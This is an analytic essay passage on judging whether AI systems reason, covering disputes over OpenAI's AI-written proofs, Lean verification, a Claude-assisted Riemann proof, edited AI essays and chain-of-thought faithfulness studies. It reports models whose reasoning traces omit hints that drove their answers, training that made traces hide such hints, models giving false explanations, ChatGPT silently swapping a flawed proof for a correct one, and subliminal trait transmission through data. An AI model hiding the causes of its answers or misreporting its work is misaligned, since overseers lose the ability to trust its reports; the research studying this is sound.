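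Mathematicians disagree about the AI mathematical works that OpenAI released. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports several reactions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it. Michael Douglas of Harvard thinks a new era began on the day of the release. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

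These judgements about correctness and clarity don't settle whether the model reasoned. A badly written paper can contain a new proof. To judge whether the model copied, it matters more how much of the mathematics already existed.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new ideas in 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems are prominent. In a separate reading of each group, an AI picked out up to three devices from the proof and compared them with earlier work, though it did not always search the literature afresh. Each device received a grade of new, new combination, incremental or unclear. The grades are provisional, because no independent expert has confirmed them and an AI reader can miss an earlier source just as the original model can.

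Xie most often found that the model had applied established methods in new settings. One manuscript, for example, applies a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to a long-standing question about Thompson's group F, an algebraic structure. Xie also lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns, so some of the ideas had already appeared in work that the manuscripts did not credit. Xie found no new theory comparable in scope to the great frameworks of modern mathematics.

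But some devices were graded as new. One concerns a question that goes back to David Hilbert, whether an algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the question for fractions remained open. The manuscript assumes that an algorithm for fractions exists and describes a procedure that alternates between trying whole numbers and running tests with that algorithm. If the equation has no whole-number solution, some test must eventually fail. The procedure would therefore decide the whole-number case, which is impossible. The manuscript has no machine-checked proof, so the result and its novelty are unconfirmed for now.

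If copying means reproducing a solution that someone had already written, it is a poor explanation of hundreds of results on open problems, even if some of them turn out to have been in print. A defender of the copying view can use the word more loosely, to mean that the model combines pieces of human work. Copying in this sense is compatible with thinking, because mathematicians also apply old theorems to new questions, and Grzankowski and colleagues note that human creativity relies heavily on reworking what others have done.

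The model is very unlikely to have found its proofs by blind search, trying vast numbers of combinations until one worked, as she might instead suggest. OpenAI did run about 10,000 agents for some 88 hours on a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, according to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*. But the average result in the 722 manuscripts took only about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. An OpenAI spokesperson said that nearly all of them came from one agent and one instruction, though some needed several attempts. A proof of research length has so many possible next steps that three hours of undirected trial and error would almost never produce one. Something must have directed the search towards promising steps, and a person who did that would get credit for reasoning.

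OpenAI selected these results from about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland has asked it to publish the failures. The failures would show how reliable the model is, but they would not make a long valid proof any more likely to arise by luck, because a few thousand attempts are negligible compared with the number of possible texts. A greater weakness is that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, according to International Business Times, so readers cannot tell whether the prompts only stated the problems or also suggested methods.

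### What a machine-checked proof establishes

About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's collection came with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or a model writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. It applies the same check whoever wrote the code, so a reader does not need to trust the author.

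Formal verification gives no protection when a theorem's formal statement doesn't mean what people think it means. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements from this leading journal that were translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. Repeated AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In 7 other cases, the original papers had left out assumptions, mostly trivial ones, without which the theorem was false. FormalConjectures, a larger collection with 3,604 statements, has had 511 such corrections.

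A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that it accompanies. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a piece of school algebra. They asked ChatGPT to translate a proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but their proof was deliberately wrong. It factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, although p(0) is 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Both factors are nonnegative for these values of x, so Lean accepted the proof. A reader who took the result as confirmation of the original argument would have been mistaken.

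Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the code needs m + 5 derivatives, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

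The proof in the English paper may differ from the one the computer checked in Lean, which a reader may not be able to follow. The Lean code is still the model's output and evidence of what the model can do. But it does not show that the reasoning in the English paper is valid, let alone that the model reached the result that way.

The value of the same certificate also depends on whether a proof already existed. By October 2026, the AI system Axiom Prover had produced accepted Lean proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems from the *Annals*. This is a considerable feat, but people had already proved all of these theorems, so the system could have followed their arguments. A Lean proof of an open problem rules out that explanation. In both cases, the check rules out that the text merely sounds like a proof, which was the copying view's best explanation of good mathematical prose.

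This question was tested in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and said he had found it with Claude. The code was 17 million lines long. Within a day or so, two organisations that support Lean and its main library jointly said that the theorem was stated correctly and that the proof was correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had used several independent checkers, run on an exported copy in case the original files contained malicious code. Two other tools confirmed that the theorem matched the library's own version of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

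Few mathematical results have been checked so thoroughly so quickly, yet the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof. People usually learn that a proof is correct by understanding it, which also gives them some idea of how its author might have thought of it. They know this proof is correct but have little other evidence of how it was devised.

### Whose ideas went into the proof

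Alpöge says that he and Claude each contributed to the claimed proof. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov, which settled a similar question in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he came up with a chain of transformations to replace it, and Claude determined how long the chain needed to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and writes that it "far outpaced me" near the end. He also admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his description of them, drawn from a machine-written summary, may make no sense.

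This testimony comes from someone who was there and is unusually candid about what he does not know, but he works for the company that makes Claude. The Lean code cannot confirm his account, because it would be the same whether Alpöge had suggested every important idea or none of them.

According to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, the London mathematician Ana Caraiani called the result in many ways a victory for human mathematics because it depends on structures that people built. She is right that it depends on earlier work, but so does every modern proof. Stepanov relied on earlier mathematicians too, and nobody takes that as a sign that he did not think. To support the view that the system only copied, a critic would have to show that the decisive step was already in the earlier work or in the prompt.

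Some of these claims are specific. Before his work on the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge was studying the Navier–Stokes problem with Tristan Buckmaster. Information Age reports that they alleged OpenAI had gained access to their data and used their ideas in its solution. OpenAI denied this. If they were right, the model's proof would still be valid, but it would be weaker evidence that the model can find such an argument on its own.

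It is also unclear who chose the questions, since a finished proof doesn't record this. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI thought of some of the problems in the October collection, because they are so specialised or go against what experts believed. They suspect that the model posed these problems itself, and OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae. Choosing a question that is both new and solvable takes judgement, so if the mathematicians are right, readers have underestimated the model's part in the work.

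Laboratory findings are less certain than a checked proof. An enzyme discovery credited to Claude in September 2026 also led to a dispute. Experiments that confirm what an enzyme does cannot show whether the model or a person had the idea first.

Anthropic could run a more informative test for the Riemann hypothesis. It could give the problem and Stepanov's proof to a version of Claude whose training ended before Alpöge began, without mentioning his chain of transformations, and repeat the attempt many times. If the model found the chain, his suggestion was not necessary. If it found the chain only when given his suggestion, the suggestion was important, though Claude might still have supplied the rest. Later models will have the published proof in their training data, so Anthropic would have to use an older model that it had kept.

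## What a published archive leaves out, and whose thought it would show

Unlike a machine-checked proof, an essay or conversation loses much of its value if nobody knows how it was produced. No checker can confirm that a remark is insightful, so readers have to rely on their own impressions. How much weight those impressions deserve depends on how many other texts the publisher rejected, what input the model was given, and who edited the text afterwards.

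### The drafts nobody sees

Suppose that a model has no real gift for insight, but 2% of its essays look insightful by luck. Someone generates n essays and publishes the best one. The chance that at least one of them looks insightful is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

which comes to 87% when n is 100. A more capable model might write such an essay 30% of the time. With these invented figures, one insightful-looking essay should move a reader who began at 20% for the capable model as follows:

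| Essays generated | Chance of at least one by luck | Chance with the capable model | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% | 15 | 79% |
| 8 | 15% | 94% | 6.3 | 61% |
| 20 | 33% | 99.9% | 3.0 | 43% |
| 100 | 87% | Almost 100% | 1.15 | 22% |

The essay could be identical in every row. A publisher who admits to picking the best of 100 supplies almost no evidence. If she adds that about 30 of the 100 were as good, the evidence becomes very strong, because a model that succeeds 2% of the time would almost never produce 30 that good.

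Selection weakens the evidence less when luck could hardly have produced the text, as with OpenAI's valid proofs. Occasional vetoes also do little damage. If Anthropic's staff held back one in twenty of Claude Opus 3's essays, and all of the withheld essays were dull, the share that looked insightful would rise only from 2% to 2.1%.

Readers also select, since people pass on the exchanges that struck them. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the hundreds of emails he has received from people who talked with a language model over a long period. Few people would write to him about a dull exchange, so even hundreds of striking transcripts are poor evidence of how often models produce them.

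### An op-ed from eight drafts

On September 8, 2020, the Guardian published an opinion piece by GPT-3 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" According to the editors' note, quoted in Mind Matters (2020), GPT-3 had produced eight essays, each with a different argument, and the editors had picked the best parts, cut lines and changed the order.

Choosing paragraphs is a stronger form of selection than choosing whole essays. If a typical draft had ten paragraphs and only one looked thoughtful, an editor could still assemble a piece with eight thoughtful paragraphs by drawing on several drafts. Changing the order can also create connections that GPT-3 did not make. Mind Matters found the published piece impressive at first sight because it had a train of thought, with an opening, a development and a close, but the editors may have created that by combining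 paragraphs from different drafts. Only a stretch that they left intact can show that GPT-3 connected one sentence with the next, and readers cannot tell where those stretches begin and end.

The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020), which appeared the same day as the Guardian article, objected that the newspaper had not published the original outputs and its edits in full. Publishing them would have repaired most of the damage. Printing one draft chosen at random would also have been better evidence than the edited article, and the editors wrote that they could have run a single essay.

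### The LaMDA interview

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, compiled and edited an interview with the company's conversational model LaMDA to persuade his colleagues that it was a person. He was arguing that LaMDA was sentient, but his editing matters just as much to anyone who reads the interview for signs of reasoning.

The internal version of *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022) ends with a description of how the transcript was edited. Lemoine had four conversations with LaMDA on March 28, and a collaborator had five on March 30. They merged the nine into one, shortened the result, and reordered some exchanges where the conversation had wandered. They sometimes combined replies that LaMDA had given in pieces after prompts such as "continue". They also reworded some of their own remarks and marked eighteen of them as edited, but they kept the wording of LaMDA's replies. Lemoine's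 introduction to the public version mentions the separate sessions and the edited prompts, but not the reordering or the combined replies.

Readers need the exact wording of the prompts as well as the replies. In one of the edited prompts, Lemoine assumes that LaMDA would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether this is true. The answer was "Absolutely". The printed question is leading, and how much weight the reply deserves depends on Lemoine's original wording. Later he asks how LaMDA's inner experience has changed during "this conversation". On the page he seems to mean the whole interview, but he was speaking in one of nine conversations. The speaker's apparent consistency from beginning to end may therefore be a result of the editing.

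The record behind the interview was much better than the interview itself. Lemoine attached the raw text of every conversation and gave the times so colleagues could find the originals in Google's logs. He also warned that the chat page did not show which model was answering, and named someone who could find out.

Literary scholars call the prefaces, notes and afterwords around a work its "paratext". Colella (2025), in *The Language of the Digital Air*, finds that publications presenting AI writing as memoir, poetry or fiction have unusually large paratexts, which give clues to how person and program shared the work. She thinks these explanations portray the author as a clever prompter. The Guardian's note and Lemoine's account of his method are explanations of this kind. Such notes are valuable, but their writers care how the work looks, so an investigator should treat them as testimony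 and check them against a log where possible.

### What the model had in front of it

If the prompt contained a detailed outline, the essay is mainly evidence that the model could fill it in. The published question may not be the whole prompt, because many services add a system prompt, an instruction that users do not see. A search tool may also have returned an article with the same argument, so retrieval could explain the essay even if its topic was absent from the training data. A correct product of two twenty-digit numbers is impressive only if the model did not call a calculator. A log of the tool calls would distinguish these cases, and it could itself be evidence of thought, since deciding what to look up and when to stop may take some planning.

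The model's name is not enough either. Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, and a test of this year's version provides little evidence about an essay that last year's version wrote.

Some companies show users only a summary of the reasoning trace, which another model may have written. For 47 × 36, a summary might read "multiplied in parts and added the results". With only this sentence, an investigator cannot change an intermediate result to see whether the answer changes too, or recompute the original activations. A summary may also leave out false starts and make a long search look like a direct argument. An archive of summaries is therefore nearly useless for finding out whether writing the steps was part of the thinking.

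### Traces that no reader can see

Hidden instructions can affect a text in ways that no reader would notice. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, which *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines. An experimenter tells a "teacher" model that it loves cats, asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discards any reply that contains anything but numbers. She then fine-tunes a "student" model on the numbers, without the instruction about cats. When she asks the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers that it is the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba.

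Nobody reading the lists would guess that their source had an instruction about cats, yet the lists carried information about it. Probably the instruction slightly shifts which digits the teacher picks, and the student matches the shift partly by acquiring the same preference.

Nief and colleagues find the effect fragile. In the open models they studied, they attribute it to LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that leaves each original table of weights W₀ alone and adds a small correction:

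W = W₀ + (α ÷ r) × BA

Here α controls the size of the correction, and B and A are two narrow tables whose shared dimension r is called the rank. A 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights has 16 million numbers, while a rank 8 correction to it has only 64,000. With a teacher that favored wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the weights instead. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so this explanation may not cover the GPT results.

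The same experiments show how much a missing line of the prompt can matter. One student trained on the wolf-lover's numbers under a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. At rank 8, it mentioned wolves 98% of the time with that prompt and 1% of the time with a prompt that called it Qwen. A reader who saw only the questions and answers could not explain the difference.

Subliminal learning is evidence that a text can carry information about its source that ordinary reading misses. But the student models acquired a preference for wolves, which is not an inference, and they trained on about 10,000 examples, far more than most archives of essays contain. The effect therefore gives no reason to expect an archive to hold a hidden record of reasoning.

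### An archive with an independent check

Researchers have learned something about a human mind from the wording of published books. *The effects of very early Alzheimer's disease on the characteristics of writing* (Garrard, Maloney and colleagues, 2005) compares Iris Murdoch's last novel, *Jackson's Dilemma* (1995), which had disappointed many critics, with her first, *Under the Net*, and with *The Sea, The Sea*, which won the Booker Prize in 1978.

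The researchers scanned the three books and counted how quickly each one introduced new words. "The dog chased the other dog", for example, has six words but only four different ones. *The Sea, The Sea* had the most varied vocabulary, while *Jackson's Dilemma*, the last novel, had the most repetitive and relied more on common words. The researchers had looked for these changes because patients with Alzheimer's disease show them in speech. Sentence structure hardly changed by their measures, although later researchers who examined more of her novels found grammatical changes.

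The reason to trust this reading of the novels is medical evidence. Garrard, Hodges and colleagues recount in *Iris Murdoch* that Hodges diagnosed Murdoch with probable Alzheimer's disease less than a year after she finished the book. On a standard test of mental functioning, she scored 20 out of 30 in November 1996 and 10 the following summer. After her death in 1999, a pathologist found widespread changes in her brain that were characteristic of the disease.

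Murdoch's printed pages are also unusually close to what she first wrote, because she worked in longhand, never owned a computer, seldom revised heavily and refused editorial interference. The Guardian's essay is not that close to its original text.

The study compared only three books, and the researchers suspected the answer before they counted. Vocabulary can also change with age or subject. *Detecting Dementia Using Lexical Analysis* describes a later project in which Le and colleagues used the crime writer P. D. James, who published until she was 88, as a comparison. They also found signs of decline in Agatha Christie's late novels, but this kind of word count is weaker evidence in her case because there is only a long-held suspicion that she was ill.

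Murdoch's novels showed a change in a capacity that everyone knew she had. A comparable check on a model's archive would require a fact about the model established independently of the archive. Developers could test saved copies from different stages of a model's training on newly invented premises to find out which copies can carry out an inference of several steps. Each copy would then write essays on the same topics, and readers who did not know which copy had written which essay would score them for signs of inference. If the scores separated the copies that could draw the inferences from those that could not, the signs would be some evidence of inference in that model's other essays. Otherwise, a reader's impression of good reasoning would be weak evidence.

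Researchers could approximate Murdoch's case by disabling the parts of a model that one kind of inference depends on and checking whether its essays deteriorate as predicted. But although pathologists broadly agree on what Alzheimer's disease looks like in a brain, there is no agreed sign of reasoning inside a model. So the tests with invented premises would have to take the place of the post-mortem, and someone who shares Block's view would still ask how the model passed them.

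### Whose essay is it?

Murdoch's doctors knew whose brain to examine, but it is less clear what the "author" of a language model's texts would be. Lemoine found that LaMDA's personas varied from one conversation to the next, and wondered whether to ask about each personality separately or about the system behind them. Suppose that an essay signed "Claude Opus 3" contained the sentence "Last month I argued the opposite, and I now think I was wrong." It would be unclear who, if anyone, had changed their mind.

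Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, recommend thinking of a conversational model as playing a character, so that people can use words such as "thinks" without crediting the model with human traits. On this view, the change of mind would belong to the character, as Hamlet's doubts belong to Hamlet and not to the actor. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) adds that the model starts with many possible characters rather than a single fixed one, and each randomly sampled word narrows them down. If someone reran the essay from "I was wrong", the character might give a different reason, and perhaps neither reason was settled until the model wrote it.

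Role play can involve cognition. An actor playing a chess master who invents winning moves on stage, rather than reciting them from a script, is playing good chess. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* likewise allows that role play differs little from authenticity in a narrow context, though it treats a professed desire for self-preservation as mere role play. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) considers the objection that a model cannot have words of its own. The paper replies that it is then unclear whose words they are, since a Google search did not find many of the models' more striking phrases. Such a search can miss paraphrases, however.

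In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), Chalmers argues that people talk to "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which he identifies with virtual entities tied to the memory thread of a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) set out his reasons in *Where is the Mind?*. He rules out the weights because they do not change during a conversation, and the same weights behave very differently in different conversations. He also rules out the hardware, because servers in New York, Texas and California may handle successive parts of one conversation, and a single chip can serve several conversations at once. That leaves the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation. If a company switches to another model halfway through, Chalmers still counts the whole thread as one individual.

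Beckmann and Butlin would count two. They describe an experiment in which Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Before Claude began the new line, its activations represented the word "rabbit", and it then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would have to build its own internal states from the transcript and might well aim for another ending. The experiment also qualifies the role-play account, because a model can settle on something before the text reveals it.

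Jonathan Birch denies that any speaker persists. He thinks the transcript and the similarity of the weights are too weak a link between one pass through the model and the next for an individual to last. Beckmann and Butlin answer that attention carries forward a great deal of information. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made after 100 tokens draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 streams from earlier positions, one for each of 8 attention heads in each of 80 layers at each position. This answer is only partly convincing because, as Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge, anyone with the transcript and the same weights can rebuild those streams almost exactly. Birch could therefore reply that the streams add no information to the two links he already counted. Still, the answer does show that later words can depend on a plan as well as on the words already written.

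Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the individual is a persona. Researchers have found patterns in activations that control traits such as sycophancy, which suggests that some personas may be stable enough to recognise again. The mind could then be a persona within a single conversation, or the same persona across all conversations with that model. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), both versions require personas to be distinct and stable enough, and Beckmann and Butlin consider the evidence preliminary.

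On another view, the person typing helps to create the speaker. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) compares a conversation with a game of Dungeons & Dragons, in which two players sustain their characters by keeping track of each other's thoughts. The LaMDA interview fits this description well. Lemoine told the model that he wanted to convince engineers that it was a person, and the character in the replies expressed the same wish.

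The invented sentence comes out differently on each view:

| View | Who changed its mind |
|---|---|
| Role play | The character, even if nothing in the model corresponds to a change of mind |
| Chalmers's thread | The thread, if both essays belong to it |
| Virtual instance | One model in one conversation, if it wrote both essays there |
| Persona within one conversation | The persona, if it stayed active through both essays |
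| Persona across conversations | The persona, even if it wrote the essays in separate conversations with the same model |
| Person and model together | A character that depends on both of them |

If Anthropic's staff paste last month's essay into a new conversation, Opus 3 can read it and disagree with it. On the virtual-instance view, it would then be disagreeing with a predecessor, so it would be false for it to write "I was wrong."

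A reader who only wants to know whether an inference took place doesn't have to settle whose thought the archive shows. To find out what the author believes, she has to decide which texts to read together. A contradiction between two essays counts against a persona that lasts across conversations, but two virtual instances can disagree, just as two people can.

### What a usable record contains

To support a claim about cognition, a publisher would ideally preserve:

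- the rule for choosing texts, and how many she left out
- the complete input, with system prompts, earlier turns, retrieved documents and the results of tool calls
- the exact output, including the raw reasoning trace, with every later edit marked
- the version of the model and the settings for the random draws
- the point at which each conversation began and ended, any switch of model, and any memory carried over
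- several runs from the same input, because a single run can mislead, as Smolin and Wilder's branching test suggested

Not every claim needs all of this. Knowing where one conversation ends and the next begins is essential for judging whether a speaker has held the same view for a year, but it matters little for judging whether a model can solve a kind of problem. Tests that change a written step also require access to the model's weights.

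Publishing everything is often unrealistic, because logs contain users' private messages and companies guard their prompts. An independent archivist could hold the full record and let researchers check claims against it. The publisher could also post a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents, so that anyone could detect later changes. Hashes would not reveal undisclosed runs, or whether the publisher chose questions because the model handled them well. Shieber's warning that a transcript may convince only the person who asked the questions therefore still applies. Announcing the questions and the number of runs in advance would help, if someone outside the company could confirm that there were no other runs.

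Claude's Corner already meets part of this standard, because Anthropic posts the essays unedited. If Anthropic also published the full prompt for each essay and the number of drafts and vetoed essays, a subscriber could put real figures for n into the calculation for selected essays.

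## Whether written reasoning shows how an answer was reached

Even when a publisher keeps the full prompt, the raw reasoning trace and the answer, a reader can follow the written steps to the answer but cannot tell from the text alone whether those steps produced it. The prompt may have affected the answer through the trace or directly.

Suppose a user asks which of four trains reaches Leeds first, and adds that her brother thinks it is the 9:15. The model writes out reasoning that adds up the travel times, compares the arrivals and ends with "so the 9:15 arrives first". The sums may have produced the answer, or the brother's remark may have produced it and the model wrote sums to match. Both are possible because the model can use attention to draw on the prompt as well as the written reasoning when it writes its answer.

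### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, treat faithfulness as a question about the route that information takes from the prompt P through the trace C to the answer A. They set three conditions for a faithful trace:

- It is sufficient if someone who reads only the trace has little doubt about the answer. In symbols, H(A | C) is low, where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. With four equally likely trains, H is 2 bits, and with no doubt left it is 0.
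- It is complete if the prompt tells someone who has read the trace almost nothing more about the answer. In symbols, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0, where I is the information that the prompt still adds.
- It is necessary if changing the trace would change the answer.

Jia and colleagues describe these conditions as logically independent, but sufficiency and completeness are closely tied. Given the trace, the prompt cannot remove more uncertainty about the answer than remains, so I(P; A | C) is never larger than H(A | C). A trace that ends by stating the answer leaves no uncertainty and therefore meets both conditions, even if the brother's remark determined the answer. Only necessity distinguishes the two explanations of the 9:15, and nobody can check it by reading a transcript.

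### Planted hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models by changing the prompt, for example by reordering the options in a multiple-choice question. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026), the models often changed their answers and wrote logical-sounding reasons that did not mention the real cause.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Brauner and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's answer changed when they cut its written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model probably did not need the missing part. An inserted mistake is a less clear test, because a model that reads the reasoning closely might notice the mistake and correct it. Lanham and colleagues found that how much the models depended on their written reasoning varied greatly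 from task to task, and that more capable models often depended on it less.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues planted hints in questions for reasoning models. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the models mentioned relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

In later results, this rate varied considerably between models. Jia and colleagues planted hints in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and examined only cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Four leading language models judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. They judged that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and in 54.3% for a somewhat larger model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

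Jia and colleagues also compared each model's answers with and without access to the trace. By this measure, Qwen3-8B depended on its trace less than the other model did, although it mentioned hints more often. They take this as a fault in the measure. The result may instead mean that mentioning an influence and depending on the trace are different properties, which would fit their view that a faithful trace must meet several conditions.

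Training also affects how often a model mentions the hints it follows. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time, and rewarded only correct answers. The model learned to follow the guess but seldom mentioned it. In another experiment, they trained a model on mathematics problems without hints and tested it on problems with wrong hints. As training went on, the model's traces mentioned the hints it followed less and less often. The researchers prevented this by letting only the trace contribute directly to the changes in the weights. The hint's value then appeared in about 90% of the traces where the model followed it, though the model followed wrong hints about as often as before.

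### What an unmentioned hint leaves open

A trace that omits the hint leaves out a cause of the answer, but the steps it does include may still have helped produce that answer. The brother's remark might have led the model to check the 9:15 first and overlook its long stop in York. The model would then have reached its answer through the sums, but the remark would have distorted them.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured both routes. They collected traces that models wrote after seeing a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, but that did not mention it. They then combined questions and traces in new ways:

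direct effect = P(question with hint, old trace) − P(question, old trace)

indirect effect = P(question, new trace) − P(question, old trace)

P is the probability that the model gives to the hinted answer. The old trace is the one the model wrote without the hint, and the new trace is the one it wrote with the hint. In an invented example, P starts at 10%. If adding only the hint raises P to 30%, the direct effect is 20 percentage points. If substituting only the new trace raises P to 45%, the indirect effect is 35 percentage points.

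With the professor's hint, the indirect effect, through the trace, was statistically distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger when the prompt's metadata contained the answer, but more of the effect went through the trace when black squares marked the favoured option.

Some of the indirect effect may be trivial, however, because a trace can contain a line such as "so the answer is B", which the model only has to copy. Removing such lines would test whether the argument itself influenced the answer.

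Zaman and Srivastava also argue that models often leave the hint out because a trace is a compressed account. They sampled many traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and the professor's hint, this chance was close to 90% when k was 16. But if each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention would be

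1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ ≈ 89%

The rise is therefore expected from a low but steady rate, and for a reader with a single trace the figure is still 13%. In the same experiments, the metadata and the black squares produced almost no rise in the small models, as expected from a rate near zero.

They have better evidence that the rest of the trace matters. When a trace did not mention the hint, replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one. The researchers used a language model to find mentions of the hint, and it missed 69% of them. But their conclusions held when they kept only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

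Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, put the hint into the trace. They asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and the models almost always included Einstein. Then they began the trace with a thought the model had not written, such as that it should avoid Einstein, and let the model continue. Across 50 such requests, the share of lists that included the expected item fell from over 99% to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason given. When the researchers asked about the omission, the models often gave a reason other than the inserted thought.

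So these models act on what their traces contain. But the inserted thought already stated the decision to leave Einstein out, so following it took no reasoning. The experiment cannot show how often a trace a model writes itself determines the answer.

### The importance of a single step

Reasoning traces can run to hundreds of steps, and they need not all matter equally. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step changes the chance that the model ends with the answer it actually gave. They stopped the trace just before a step, let the model continue 50 times, and counted how often it reached that answer. Then they did the same with the step included. The importance of a step a that follows the text s is

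importance = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where V(s) is the probability of reaching the answer from s, and Q(s, a) is the probability once the model has also written a.

One reasoning trace for a competition geometry problem contains two remarks that look alike. The first is that the model may have set up the problem incorrectly and will check again. The second, 85 steps later, is that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first remark did not change the probability of the final answer, but the second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to about 94%.

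With 50 continuations, an estimate near 52% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a jump of 42 points is far too large to be noise. Smaller changes are harder to detect, so Du and colleagues looked for shifts that lasted over the following steps. They called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% confident that it had moved the probability by more than 10 points.

Most of the data came from three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, each answering 180 mathematics problems ten times. In the smallest model's test data, only about 2% of steps were consequential.

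The researchers then tested whether a judge who sees only the text can find these steps. Language models without special training did so poorly. The best of them, Qwen3.6-27B, beat chance, but on the main test its score was about a ninth of what an ideal judge could have achieved, given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues also trained critics, which are language models fine-tuned on measured examples, and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each critic rated most important:

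| Final answer | Share of top-rated steps that were consequential | Approximate limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

On competition problems from a set the critics had not trained on, the share for right answers was 18–29%. Some of the critics' success with wrong answers may have come easily, because the consequential step was often the one in which the model stated its answer. Right answers matter more to someone who wants to know how a model solved a problem, and for those the text was a poor guide.

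All the judges and critics were language models, so a mathematician might do better. Traces from larger models, or on other subjects, might also be easier to judge. Because of cost, Du and colleagues mostly studied models with their thinking mode switched off. They studied one model with it on, but left out its longest traces.

A step can also have no importance in this sense and still be part of the calculation. A model that works out 47 × 36 in parts will almost always write 282 (47 × 6), so resampling from just before that step gives the right product about as often as resampling from just after it, even if the model later uses the number. Du and colleagues make the same point about logical expressions. Resampling shows where the trace could easily have gone another way, while altering a step shows whether the model uses what it wrote.

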